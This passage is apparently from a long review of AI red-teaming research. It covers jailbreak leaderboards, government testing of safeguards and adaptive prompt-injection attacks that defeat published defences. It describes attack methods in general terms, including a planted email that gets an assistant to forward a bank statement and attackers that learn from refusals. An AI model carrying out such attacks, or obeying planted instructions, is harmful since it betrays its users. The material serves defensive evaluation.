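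Twenty of the 22 participants saw red teaming as searching an enormous space of possible prompts for as many successful attacks as possible. Nineteen tested only single prompts and replies. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues consider this a serious gap, and cite an experiment in which certain models were 71 per cent more vulnerable after five turns of conversation in English. Ten reused other people's datasets, along with their definitions of harm and their faults. Some complained that two popular datasets, AdvBench and BeaverTails, contained many reworded versions of the same request.

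Participants also struggled to say when an attack had succeeded. A model might answer a question about bombs with instructions that wouldn't work, and researchers disagreed about whether to count that. One participant pointed out that it takes a specialist to judge whether a recipe for poison gas is accurate, but none of the 22 had worked with anyone from outside computer science on red teaming. One participant found that a model that was safe in any single language could still fail when he switched languages between the phrases of a sentence.

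These interviews are weak evidence of how large companies test for security. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues left out projects on security exploits and code generation when recruiting, so the study includes few people who attack agents or break into products. The findings may also be dated. One participant said the field was about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, which suggests that some interviews took place in 2024. OpenAI now runs attackers that adapt over several turns. The study is better evidence about published attack sets, which matter most to organisations that can't afford much else.

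### Remedies that compete for the same money

The critics agree that current testing is too narrow, but they disagree about what it leaves out. Sinha and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2024 review with Feffer, want AI red teaming to become a branch of the older practice of attacking computer networks. They compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on network red teams. None of the AI papers described the usual preliminaries, such as agreeing terms with the system's owner or scanning for weak points, and none of the network papers described an attack on an AI component. Papers are an imperfect guide to practice, since firms have little reason to publish the terms they agree with their testers, but the two groups seem to work largely separately.

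Sinha and colleagues want AI testers to have a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. A bank might decide that its likeliest attacker is a fraudster with an ordinary account who wants other customers' details. The testers would then try the easiest way to get those details, which may be a stolen password. Sinha and colleagues criticise jailbreak research for focusing on small gains in success rates without checking whether the attacker could have found the same material by searching the web. They also want rules of engagement, agreed in advance, that cover what the testers may touch, what legal protection they have and when they may publish.

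*AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (2026), by the security company SpecterOps, puts even more weight on conventional security. The company grants that some attacks are unique to AI, but says that most of the risk in companies' AI systems comes from familiar failures in software that now has wider access. For example, if a personnel department's AI assistant runs under an account that can also open the payroll files, an intern who asks what the directors earn may get an answer without a jailbreak. The remedy is "least privilege", giving each account only the access it needs.

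The claim about "most" risk rests on one author's experience at work. SpecterOps also has a commercial interest in this claim, since its *Secure your AI Enterprise* advertises AI red teaming and a product that maps how an intruder could move from one account to another. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and least privilege is good advice regardless, but a company that looks for access problems will find a lot of them.

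Ren and colleagues, like Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, instead want testers to learn from the people who use these systems, especially teenagers, older people and others who may be easily harmed, and to define harms with help from specialists in the relevant field. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues think red teaming already focuses too much on technical exploits and malicious attackers. Majumdar and colleagues want to combine the two approaches, with ethicists and policy experts working alongside engineers.

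With a fixed budget, each side's remedy worsens the problem the other side complains about. Suppose a company can pay for 40 days of testing on a chatbot. If it follows Sinha and colleagues, it will rank possible attackers by likelihood and damage, and spend most of the 40 days on the top few. A teenager who becomes distressed after weeks of conversation with the chatbot may never appear on that list, because no attacker is involved. If the company instead spends 20 days with teenagers and psychologists, the testers posing as fraudsters have half as long to find a way in. The exercises that gave people less than an hour showed that spreading the time thinly over every concern doesn't solve the problem either.

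Sinha and colleagues accept part of the opposing case, advising teams to consult psychologists, sociologists, chemists or virologists when the goals of a test call for it. They also present its argument that AI differs so much from other software that the habits of computer security would hold back a young field. They reply that attackers target the weakest point, wherever it is. This reply is convincing for theft and hijacked agents, but it does not address harms that involve no attacker.

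Funding the two kinds of work separately would probably be better. User research and evaluations can uncover much of the harm that happens without an attacker, and they don't require people who are good at breaking into things. But a company facing a demand for "red teaming" might then pay for only one of them. For security alone, Sinha and colleagues have the more useful programme, but they need some of what the other critics want, because an attacker can write in any language and a team without a chemist can't tell a dangerous chemistry answer from a nonsensical one. Neither programme would have helped the contractors who paused the weather sensors, because they had already found the flaw.

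### Tests that critics want added

The table lists tests that critics consider missing or too rare. Some developers already run several of them, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. The critics' complaint is about common practice, and much of their evidence comes from published research, which may lag behind what the largest companies do.

| Test | Who asks for it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attackers | Majumdar and colleagues; Sinha and colleagues, as part of imitating real adversaries | A fixed list can't show what happens when an attacker learns from a refusal and tries something else. |
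| Long conversations | Alvarado Garcia and colleagues; Majumdar and colleagues | A model may refuse a direct request but comply when the user approaches it gradually and hides the purpose. |
| Indirect prompt injection | Sinha and colleagues, who list prompt injection among the risks that network red teams must learn to test | Attackers can reach an agent through the material it reads, without ever talking to it. |
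| Whole-product tests | Majumdar and colleagues; Sinha and colleagues; Bullwinkel and colleagues | Safe components can combine into an unsafe product, and the easiest way in may be through ordinary software. |
| Other languages | Feffer and colleagues; Majumdar and colleagues; Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | Safeguards that work in English may fail in a less common language or in a mixture of languages. |
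| Insiders | Majumdar and colleagues | An employee may already have access that an outsider would have to break in to get. |
| Supply chain | Majumdar and colleagues | A tampered model file or software library can compromise a product before anyone sends it a prompt. |
| Detection and response | Majumdar and colleagues | False alarms can hide a real attack, and staff trained on ordinary computer incidents may misread a failure in an AI system. |
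| Retesting after updates | Majumdar and colleagues; Feffer and colleagues, who ask how organisers will check repairs | An update or a repair can introduce new flaws, and earlier results may no longer apply. |

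## The case that testing makes models harder to break

Some of the organisations that do the most testing accept much of this criticism. Microsoft's red team, OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) acknowledge that testing can't make a model unbreakable. They defend testing because testers find flaws in time for developers to fix them, and because each round of fixes makes the next attack harder.

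### The argument from cost

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, makes this argument at the greatest length. It starts from a familiar idea in computer security, that an attacker with enough skill and money can break any system. Defenders therefore try to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. A thief who expects to make $500 from a hijacked account won't spend $5,000 hijacking it.

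They think language models leave defenders in the same position, partly because of a theoretical result. If a model has any chance of producing a particular text, some sufficiently long prompt will make it do so. Training a model to refuse makes that prompt harder to find but can't rule it out. Microsoft therefore put its Phi-3 models through "break-fix cycles", in which it repeatedly attacked and repaired them. Bullwinkel and colleagues hope prompt injection will become as manageable as the buffer overflow, a memory error that troubled software in the early 2000s. Engineers never eliminated it, but layers of defence and safer design now prevent most of the harm. Cattell, although he criticises red teaming, also wants models to be hard to break.

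The argument is weaker for attackers who aren't seeking profit. A terrorist group won't compare the price of a jailbreak with its market value, so a safeguard stops the group only if getting past it takes more skill, time or money than the group has. Once someone has found a jailbreak, others can also use it with much less effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that handwritten jailbreaks circulate widely on internet forums, where anyone can copy them for free. A developer that wants to keep jailbreaking difficult has to keep finding and closing these shared jailbreaks for as long as it offers the model.

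### Finding flaws in time to fix them

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how outside testers got sexual images out of DALL-E, an early image generator, by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened its defences against this technique before releasing the product.

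For DALL-E 3, OpenAI also turned some of the testers' discoveries into evaluations. It had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' own, then used another GPT-4 program to check that each bad request was either refused or made safe before it reached the image generator. Expert testing is expensive, but the evaluations let OpenAI reuse the experts' findings on later versions at little cost.

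Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming on its own is "not a panacea". Smaller organisations may not be able to afford it, and its results go out of date as developers change their products. As models get better at specialised subjects, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

### A cycle of testing and repair

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives a more detailed account. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

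OpenAI gave the testers far more access than any customer has. They could try prototypes of safeguards and use versions of the model with some guardrails removed. They could also read OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off some protections so the testers could attack the others separately, and it stopped its systems from banning their accounts.

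The testers then searched for universal jailbreaks, by hand and with automated attacks, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. The two teams met about once a week. The reports led OpenAI to change the product, correct how it enforced its policies, and retrain its classifiers, the programs that flag harmful text. UK AISI also found faults in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

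After OpenAI made its repairs, UK AISI attacked again and, according to OpenAI, concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks towards the end, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. A determined attacker could open another account, but that would take more time.

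OpenAI wrote this account and included no measurements of the safeguards before and after. UK AISI published only a short post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which confirms that it had deep access and refers readers to the companies for details. That unusual access also makes the findings harder to interpret, because it helped the testers find flaws quickly, and OpenAI points out that outsiders would have had much more trouble finding some of them.

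The US institute CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and found two conventional software flaws. They at first seemed useless to an attacker because the product had other protections, but the testers then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combination worked about half the time, and would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

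These examples could all be called "penetrate and patch". But a test can also lead to a better design, as the trouble with WildGuard suggested. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government testing of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for jailbreaks. Anthropic patched several of the weaknesses the testers found, but one universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

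Microsoft's team had a similar experience with a video-processing application that relied on an outdated component. A specially made video file could make the application reach parts of Microsoft's internal network. The developers updated the component and moved it into an isolated environment without network access, which should limit the damage from any future flaw in it.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

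UK AISI has the best-known figures on whether attacks are getting harder. Its testers look mainly for universal jailbreaks because a harmful project takes many exchanges with a model, as Xander Davies of UK AISI explains in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of tests on more than 30 models. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak one system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to jailbreak the other. Both attacks got the model to comply with a high proportion of the forbidden requests.

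UK AISI doesn't name the systems it compared or say whether the same company made both, so part of the difference may reflect different developers rather than progress over time. The tasks also differed, since the expert broke the weaker system with a publicly known vulnerability but had to invent a new universal jailbreak for the stronger one. That is still a real gain for defenders, because a novice can copy a public method but would take far longer than seven hours to invent one. But if the new jailbreak became public and nobody fixed the flaw behind it, the next attacker might again need only ten minutes.

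UK AISI also chose biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, for its 40-fold comparison. It found jailbreaks much more easily for requests outside biology, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Even for biological misuse, basic and widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models. UK AISI had listed no update of the comparison among its red team's posts by late November 2026, so its figures don't show whether the improvement has continued at that rate.

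### The FAR.AI leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures and compares developers by name. The researchers did the work for FAR.AI, a non-profit that also tests models for developers before release. Over two weeks in June and July 2026, they tried the same jailbreaks on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

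Timm and colleagues began with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. Some place a forbidden request inside another task, such as completing a technical document, and others disguise the request's wording. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, of which the researchers tried 1,500. A program picked 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red teamer put together the other 500.

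The requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests per area. If at least half succeeded, it tried 24 more, and if at least half of those succeeded, it ran all 72 requests for the area. It called a combination a universal jailbreak if at least 75 per cent of the 72 succeeded. A jailbreak could therefore qualify by working in one area alone, which is a narrower meaning of "universal" than usual.

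| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 in each area |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 in each area |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one area. Many of them share techniques, so they don't represent 385 separate flaws, and the expert mostly found the same weak points as the random search. Even so, a model is not well defended if most of one person's combinations work on it.

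FAR.AI estimated the cost by multiplying the price of one attempt by the number of combinations an attacker would have to try and the number of attempts each would need, adjusting for combinations that are nearly the same. It assumed that the attacker already had its tools and discarded weak combinations after a few tries. If the attacker instead tests every combination thoroughly, the estimate for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 rises from $102 to $719. The dollar amounts are therefore rough, and leave out the attacker's labour. The models ranked in the same order under every assumption FAR.AI tried.

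Automated judges decided whether each reply counted as harmful help. Human reviewers checked a sample of 600 replies and found that the judges had missed 24 per cent of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the failed attempts, so the counts for Grok and Gemini may be too low. The zeros don't seem to result from lenient judging, since the reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 replies from two closely related models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Neither the judges nor the reviewers checked whether harmful instructions were correct.

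FAR.AI used these tests to define what it calls a Minimal Standard. To meet it, a developer's safeguards must prevent any known or easily discovered jailbreak of these kinds from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard covers only static attacks, because running adaptive attacks against every model and request would have cost too much. FAR.AI says that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure, but that a model that fails lacks defences other companies have already publicly described and put into use.

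This is a sensible way to use a static test. A developer that fails it can't reasonably claim that the problem is beyond current knowledge. The standard also avoids the dispute over how much security is enough, because it only requires a company to do what its competitors already do. The test checks for known techniques, so it is closer to an evaluation than to red teaming, although building it required red teamers.

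*aiXamine* (2026) provides some independent support for the ranking of developers, using older models. On one static set of jailbreaks, Claude 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 all scored between 94 and 100 out of 100 for resistance. Against PAIR, an adaptive attack, they scored 96, 75, 38 and 20 respectively. Anthropic and OpenAI again had the highest scores, but a buyer who saw only the static results would have thought the four models about equally safe.

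### Later attacks on the strongest models

FAR.AI's zeros depend on how hard it searched. The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on the cost for someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools, and it doesn't show what a skilled person would need to spend. The same bound applies to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for biological weapons, where the random search also found nothing.

UK AISI's results for some of the same models suggest that a skilled person might need to spend much less. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI had developed one in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks for an agent. Even at $1,000 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost less than half FAR.AI's lower bound. OpenAI updated the safeguards after UK AISI's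 test, so FAR.AI may have attacked a stronger version. FAR.AI also attacked the models only through chat messages, while UK AISI's tests included agents.

UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card*. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, the organisation behind the leaderboard, so FAR.AI doesn't treat the leaderboard's zero as proof of security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a narrower cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which reportedly led the US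 government to cut off access to the model within days of its launch.

In February 2026, UK AISI reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against some of the best-defended systems. These included Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, against which more than 3,700 hours of human red teaming had achieved only one full success. The 40-fold figure is based on hours of expert effort, which are a poor guide to the cost for an attacker who can leave a program running. Defenders can reply that running such a program costs more than copying a jailbreak, and that UK AISI worked with companies on defences against its attack techniques. Both points are fair, but the cost argument now needs figures for computing as well as labour.

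Even so, the stronger models are harder to break than the weaker ones. Breaking the systems that resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations took specialists or an unusually powerful automated attack. On Grok 4.5, about one in sixteen combinations worked when a program chose them at random. The defenders' case depends only on this difference in effort, and the evidence for it is good. But the evidence doesn't justify using "none found" as an estimate of how secure the stronger models are.

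### What happens when only some models improve

FAR.AI warns that an attacker stopped by one company's safeguards could move to another company's model. If Grok 4.5 can give equally useful help, the attacker's cost is closer to $58 than to the cost of getting past Anthropic's safeguards. Testing may still protect Anthropic's customers and reputation, but it protects everyone else much less as long as a comparable model is easy to break.

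Safeguards also differ by subject within the same model. An expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as its predecessor or worse. UK AISI explains that developers may build a monitoring program for one kind of request, which leaves the others exposed. It adds that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to protect, because strict filters inconvenience fewer honest users. Cybersecurity is harder to protect because defenders need to ask many of the same questions as attackers.

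Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, pose the greatest difficulty. UK AISI says that users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and turn off any monitoring around it. The developer can't fix copies it no longer controls. In the *aiXamine* comparison, two open models from the Qwen family scored 99 out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks, higher than Claude 4.5. That resistance is useful to a company that runs one of them as a customer chatbot, but it doesn't protect against someone who downloads the model and removes the refusals.

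UK AISI argues that uneven and temporary protection is still worth having. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so poorly guarded models will eventually be able to do what the leading ones do today. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay attackers' cheap access to a dangerous ability, which gives defenders time to use the same ability for defense and governments time to prepare. This is probably the best answer to the complaint that every model can be broken. But the delay lasts only until one sufficiently capable model comes out without strong safeguards, and FAR.AI's results suggest that for some abilities the delay could be short.

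### Whether testing caused the gains

Making a model more capable evidently isn't enough to give it strong safeguards. More capable models might be better at recognising an attack, which would be one reason other than testing why the stronger models have become harder to break. UK AISI checked this with attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, comparing each model's resistance with its score on a set of hard science questions. Capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (an R² of 0.097).

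Spending on safeguards is a more serious rival explanation. UK AISI attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into "developing, testing, and deploying defences", which doesn't separate testing from the rest. FAR.AI similarly credits more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced comparable safeguards with ChatGPT Agent that July. A company that adds a good filter will make its model harder to break even if nobody outside tests it. No developer has published a comparison of two similar models that had the same safeguards budget but different amounts of testing, so we can't tell how much of the 40-fold difference came from spending and how much from testing.

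Individual repairs are better evidence than the overall trend that testing adds something spending on safeguards alone would not. However much OpenAI spent on a more accurate classifier, it would not have closed the configuration gaps that UK AISI found. Someone had to discover them by attacking the complete product. Similarly, CAISI's testers had to build a working attack to learn that the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were dangerous.

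A fix is more useful if it also stops attacks that nobody has tried yet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a known jailbreak, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google is less hopeful, saying that such fixes need long-term work across several disciplines. FAR.AI's own tests also give some reason for caution. It assumed that developers had already blocked the exact originals of public jailbreaks, so it adapted them. The adapted versions worked on two of the four flagship models, so at least two companies seem to have left the underlying weaknesses in place.

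The value of more testing therefore depends on what a developer has already built. Anthropic and OpenAI have blocked the common techniques, and they need skilled attackers to find the ones that still work. SpaceXAI and Google could learn something from more red teaming too, but FAR.AI has already shown that well-known techniques work on their models, and the remedies are public. They would probably do more good by spending any additional money on safeguards, with enough testing afterwards to check that the safeguards work.

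## Whether test attackers are as strong as real ones

Many researchers who publish new safeguards test them only with static attacks, as FAR.AI did for its leaderboard. Real attackers can change their approach after a refusal, so unless they give up easily, a good score on such a test is weak evidence of security.

### Why a fixed list overstates security

Suppose a developer collects 500 known prompt injections, most of which tell an assistant to disregard its earlier instructions. The developer builds a filter that looks for such wording and tests it on the same list. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches their goal, is close to zero. But an attacker whose message is blocked can rewrite it, for instance so that forwarding a bank statement looks like a routine step in the user's own request. The filter may let this version through because it checks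 only for the wording of known attacks.

This can happen without any dishonesty. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDojo* that researchers have tested most defences against indirect prompt injection only on the handwritten attacks that come with a benchmark. A defence can do well on those attacks by picking up superficial features they share. The *aiXamine* comparison showed that whole models can also do well against static attacks and badly against adaptive ones.

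Slight changes to a photograph can make an image-recognition program misidentify it. For years, researchers published defences against this that others soon broke with variants of known attacks. In 2020, one team broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence being tested, so a weak adaptive test can mislead too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the testing of language-model defences is now worse than the testing of image defences was a decade ago. Researchers either reuse old attack prompts or run a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence.

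Nasr and colleagues want to test language models by the standard of cryptography, which goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. A defence that works only because nobody has studied it will stop working once someone does.

### How an adaptive attack works

Most adaptive attacks repeat four steps. Take an attacker who wants someone's email assistant to forward a bank statement:

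1. **Propose.** The attacker writes several versions of the message to plant in the mailbox.
2. **Score.** They try each version and judge how close the assistant came to forwarding the statement.
3. **Select.** They keep the versions that came closest.
4. **Update.** They work out why those did better and use this to write the next batch.

A person can do all of this by hand. In an automated attack, a language model usually writes the messages, and a program keeps track of the scores.

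Scoring is the hardest step to automate. If the attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded, and every attempt fails, it has no information to help it improve. To address this, Nasr and colleagues had another model read the target's replies and grade each attempt from 1 to 10. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes the same problem in attackers trained through reinforcement learning, which rewards success. Against a leading model, an untrained attacker may fail every time and so learn nothing. The paper proposes training the attacker on a series of increasingly tough targets first. If a developer skips this training and reports a success rate of zero, the result may show only that the attacker was weak.

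### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked twelve published defences, which fall into four families:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model doesn't lose sight of it. RPO adds specially optimised wording that discourages harmful replies.
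- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use a separate program to flag suspicious text.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

The paper distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker can see everything inside the model. An attacker at the middle level sees the model's outputs and the numerical scores it gives to possible words, and one at the lowest level sees only the finished text. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work. The options were a method that uses the model's internal calculations, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, a search program that evolves its attacks, and a contest for human attackers.

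They ran the search program on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents with tools such as email and Slack, using 80 combinations of a user's request and an attacker's goal. Each cell in the table shows the success rate of AgentDojo's standard fixed attack, followed by that of the search program.

| Defence added | On Gemini 2.5 Pro | On GPT-5 Mini | On MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
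| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

MetaSecAlign, one of the twelve defences, is a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injections. Its designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time, but the search program succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The four defences missing from the table did no better. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. They also got past Data Sentinel every time.

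The GPT-5 Mini column most clearly shows what a static test can miss. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence added, so it couldn't show whether any of the seven defences helped. Someone who tested only with that attack could have installed any one of them and concluded that the defence worked perfectly.

The paper is commonly summarised as showing that Spotlighting went from allowing about 1 per cent of attacks to allowing over 95 per cent. But the 1 per cent was measured with Spotlighting added to MetaSecAlign, which allowed only 5 per cent on its own. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly reduced the success rate of even the fixed attack, so that result already gave reason to doubt the defence.

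GPT-5 Mini resisted the attacks better than the other models, and Spotlighting seems to have helped it, since the search program's success rate fell from 75 to 47 per cent. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would break this model too, but they didn't test that. They ran the search only once for each scenario and say that results vary a lot between runs, so differences of this size may be due to chance. PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74 to 39 per cent.

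An attacker who knows how a defence works can beat it more often, as tests of the defence MELON showed. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the planted text and not from the user, so MELON raises an alarm. On a Llama model, the search program beat MELON 76 per cent of the time without a description of the defence. When the researchers gave it a full description, it soon began writing instructions that applied only if the agent was doing the user's real task, and its success rate rose to 95 per cent. A real attacker could learn how MELON works from its designers' published paper.

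### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. Contestants wrote the text to be planted and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it read it. They weren't told whether a defence was active. Shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged people to keep refining an attack after it worked.

The contest and the search program had 29 scenarios in common. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent of them, with up to 800 tries at each. This comparison favours the humans because it compares a crowd with one run of one program. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the program beat the other two. A good automated attacker was roughly as strong as a committed individual, and much of the contest's advantage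 came from having many contestants.

Most entries failed. The researchers give success rates for 30 pairings of a model with a defence, and in 23 of them fewer than one entry in ten worked. A developer who judged the threat by the average contestant would have greatly underestimated it, since only one person needs to find an attack that works.

### What the researchers recommend

Nasr and colleagues say that a near-zero attack success rate on a public benchmark is often a sign that a defence will be easy to break. They think researchers should try hard to break their own defences by hand before publishing, and release them in a form that others can easily attack. They also want companies to tell their human red teamers exactly which defences they face.

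They also recommend automated attackers, but warn that surviving one doesn't prove a defence is robust. Automated scoring can also be misleading. In one run, the attacker repeated a string of characters many times, which made the target likely to repeat it too. This got a high score but showed nothing about security, so the researchers checked their successful attacks by hand.

### What the twelve failures leave open

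The researchers chose not to study how hard each defence was to break. They think a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary chips can break it within 24 hours. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft would instead ask whether the attack costs more than it earns. By that standard, a defence that takes a day on a cluster to break might be enough to protect an account worth $500.

But the paper reports that the search program needed few tries when it succeeded. With a defence in place, the median number of tries before the first success was between 14 and 46 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 38 and 110 on GPT-5 Mini, excluding scenarios where the program never succeeded. With so few tries needed, the argument from cost fails for most of these defences.

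A real attacker would often learn less from each try, though. The search program could read the target's outputs and, when it attacked a filter, the filter's confidence that the text was malicious. A stranger who plants a message in someone's mailbox usually sees neither. But a stranger can open an account with the same assistant and practise on their own mailbox, which wouldn't work against an assistant that a bank has built for its own staff.

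The targets were also mostly single defences, whereas a large developer combines several. Nasr and colleagues say their attacks still worked against combined filters, but their main results test one added defence at a time. The last column of the table comes closest to testing layers, because each defence there is added to a specially trained model, and only PIGuard kept the success rate below 80 per cent. None of these set-ups included people who watch for suspicious accounts and close them. UK AISI's tests of complete commercial systems are a better guide to that situation, and its experts needed hours to find a universal jailbreak. Nasr and colleagues showed that reported success rates for individual defences are unreliable, but not that a well-run product will fail within a few dozen tries.

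### Tests with cheaper attackers

Ma and colleagues call the twelve-defence study a valuable worst case, but object that its attacks often needed human guidance, which makes the work hard for others to repeat. They built a cheaper attacker that has no information about which defence is in use. It receives only a count of how many times its planted text worked, which a real thief could get by counting the payments that arrive. A language model then suggests why some versions of the text worked better and writes a new one.

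This attacker still got past defences that had looked perfect. PIGuard blocked every static attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but the success rate rose to 28 per cent once the attacks adapted. Nasr and colleagues reached success rates between 49 and 71 per cent against the same filter, though on other models and a different set of tasks. An attack success rate depends on both the defence and the attacker, so a tester can lower it by using a weaker attacker.

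Other teams have found similar results. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already bypassed eight defences for agents, succeeding more than half the time against each. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on a small model succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, although static attacks had low success rates against all three. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the static figure covers 420 cases and the adaptive one covers only 40, chosen for being vulnerable.

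### What the attacker learns between rounds

An adaptive attacker gets more attempts than a static one, so it might do better through persistence alone. Jain, Hartmann and Li tested this in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), using 21 scenarios they wrote in which a model does a job, such as reviewing academic papers or drafting replies to customers, while an attacker controls part of what the model reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered every earlier round, but the defender started afresh each round, as if the attacker had opened a new chat.

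In the first round, the attackers succeeded in no battles against Opus or GPT-5.4 and in 1 per cent of those against Gemini. After 15 rounds, they had succeeded in 7.9 per cent of battles against Opus, 9.5 per cent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 per cent against Gemini. The rates were still rising at that point, and the researchers had chosen 15 rounds only to limit the cost.

In a separate experiment on three scenarios, some attackers could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and others couldn't. Both groups had 15 tries. The attackers with memory won 13 of 36 battles, and those without won none. The numbers are small, and two of the 13 wins were hardly failures by the defender, because the code it approved had already been repaired by the attacker. Even so, the result is strong evidence that learning from the replies matters more than the number of tries.

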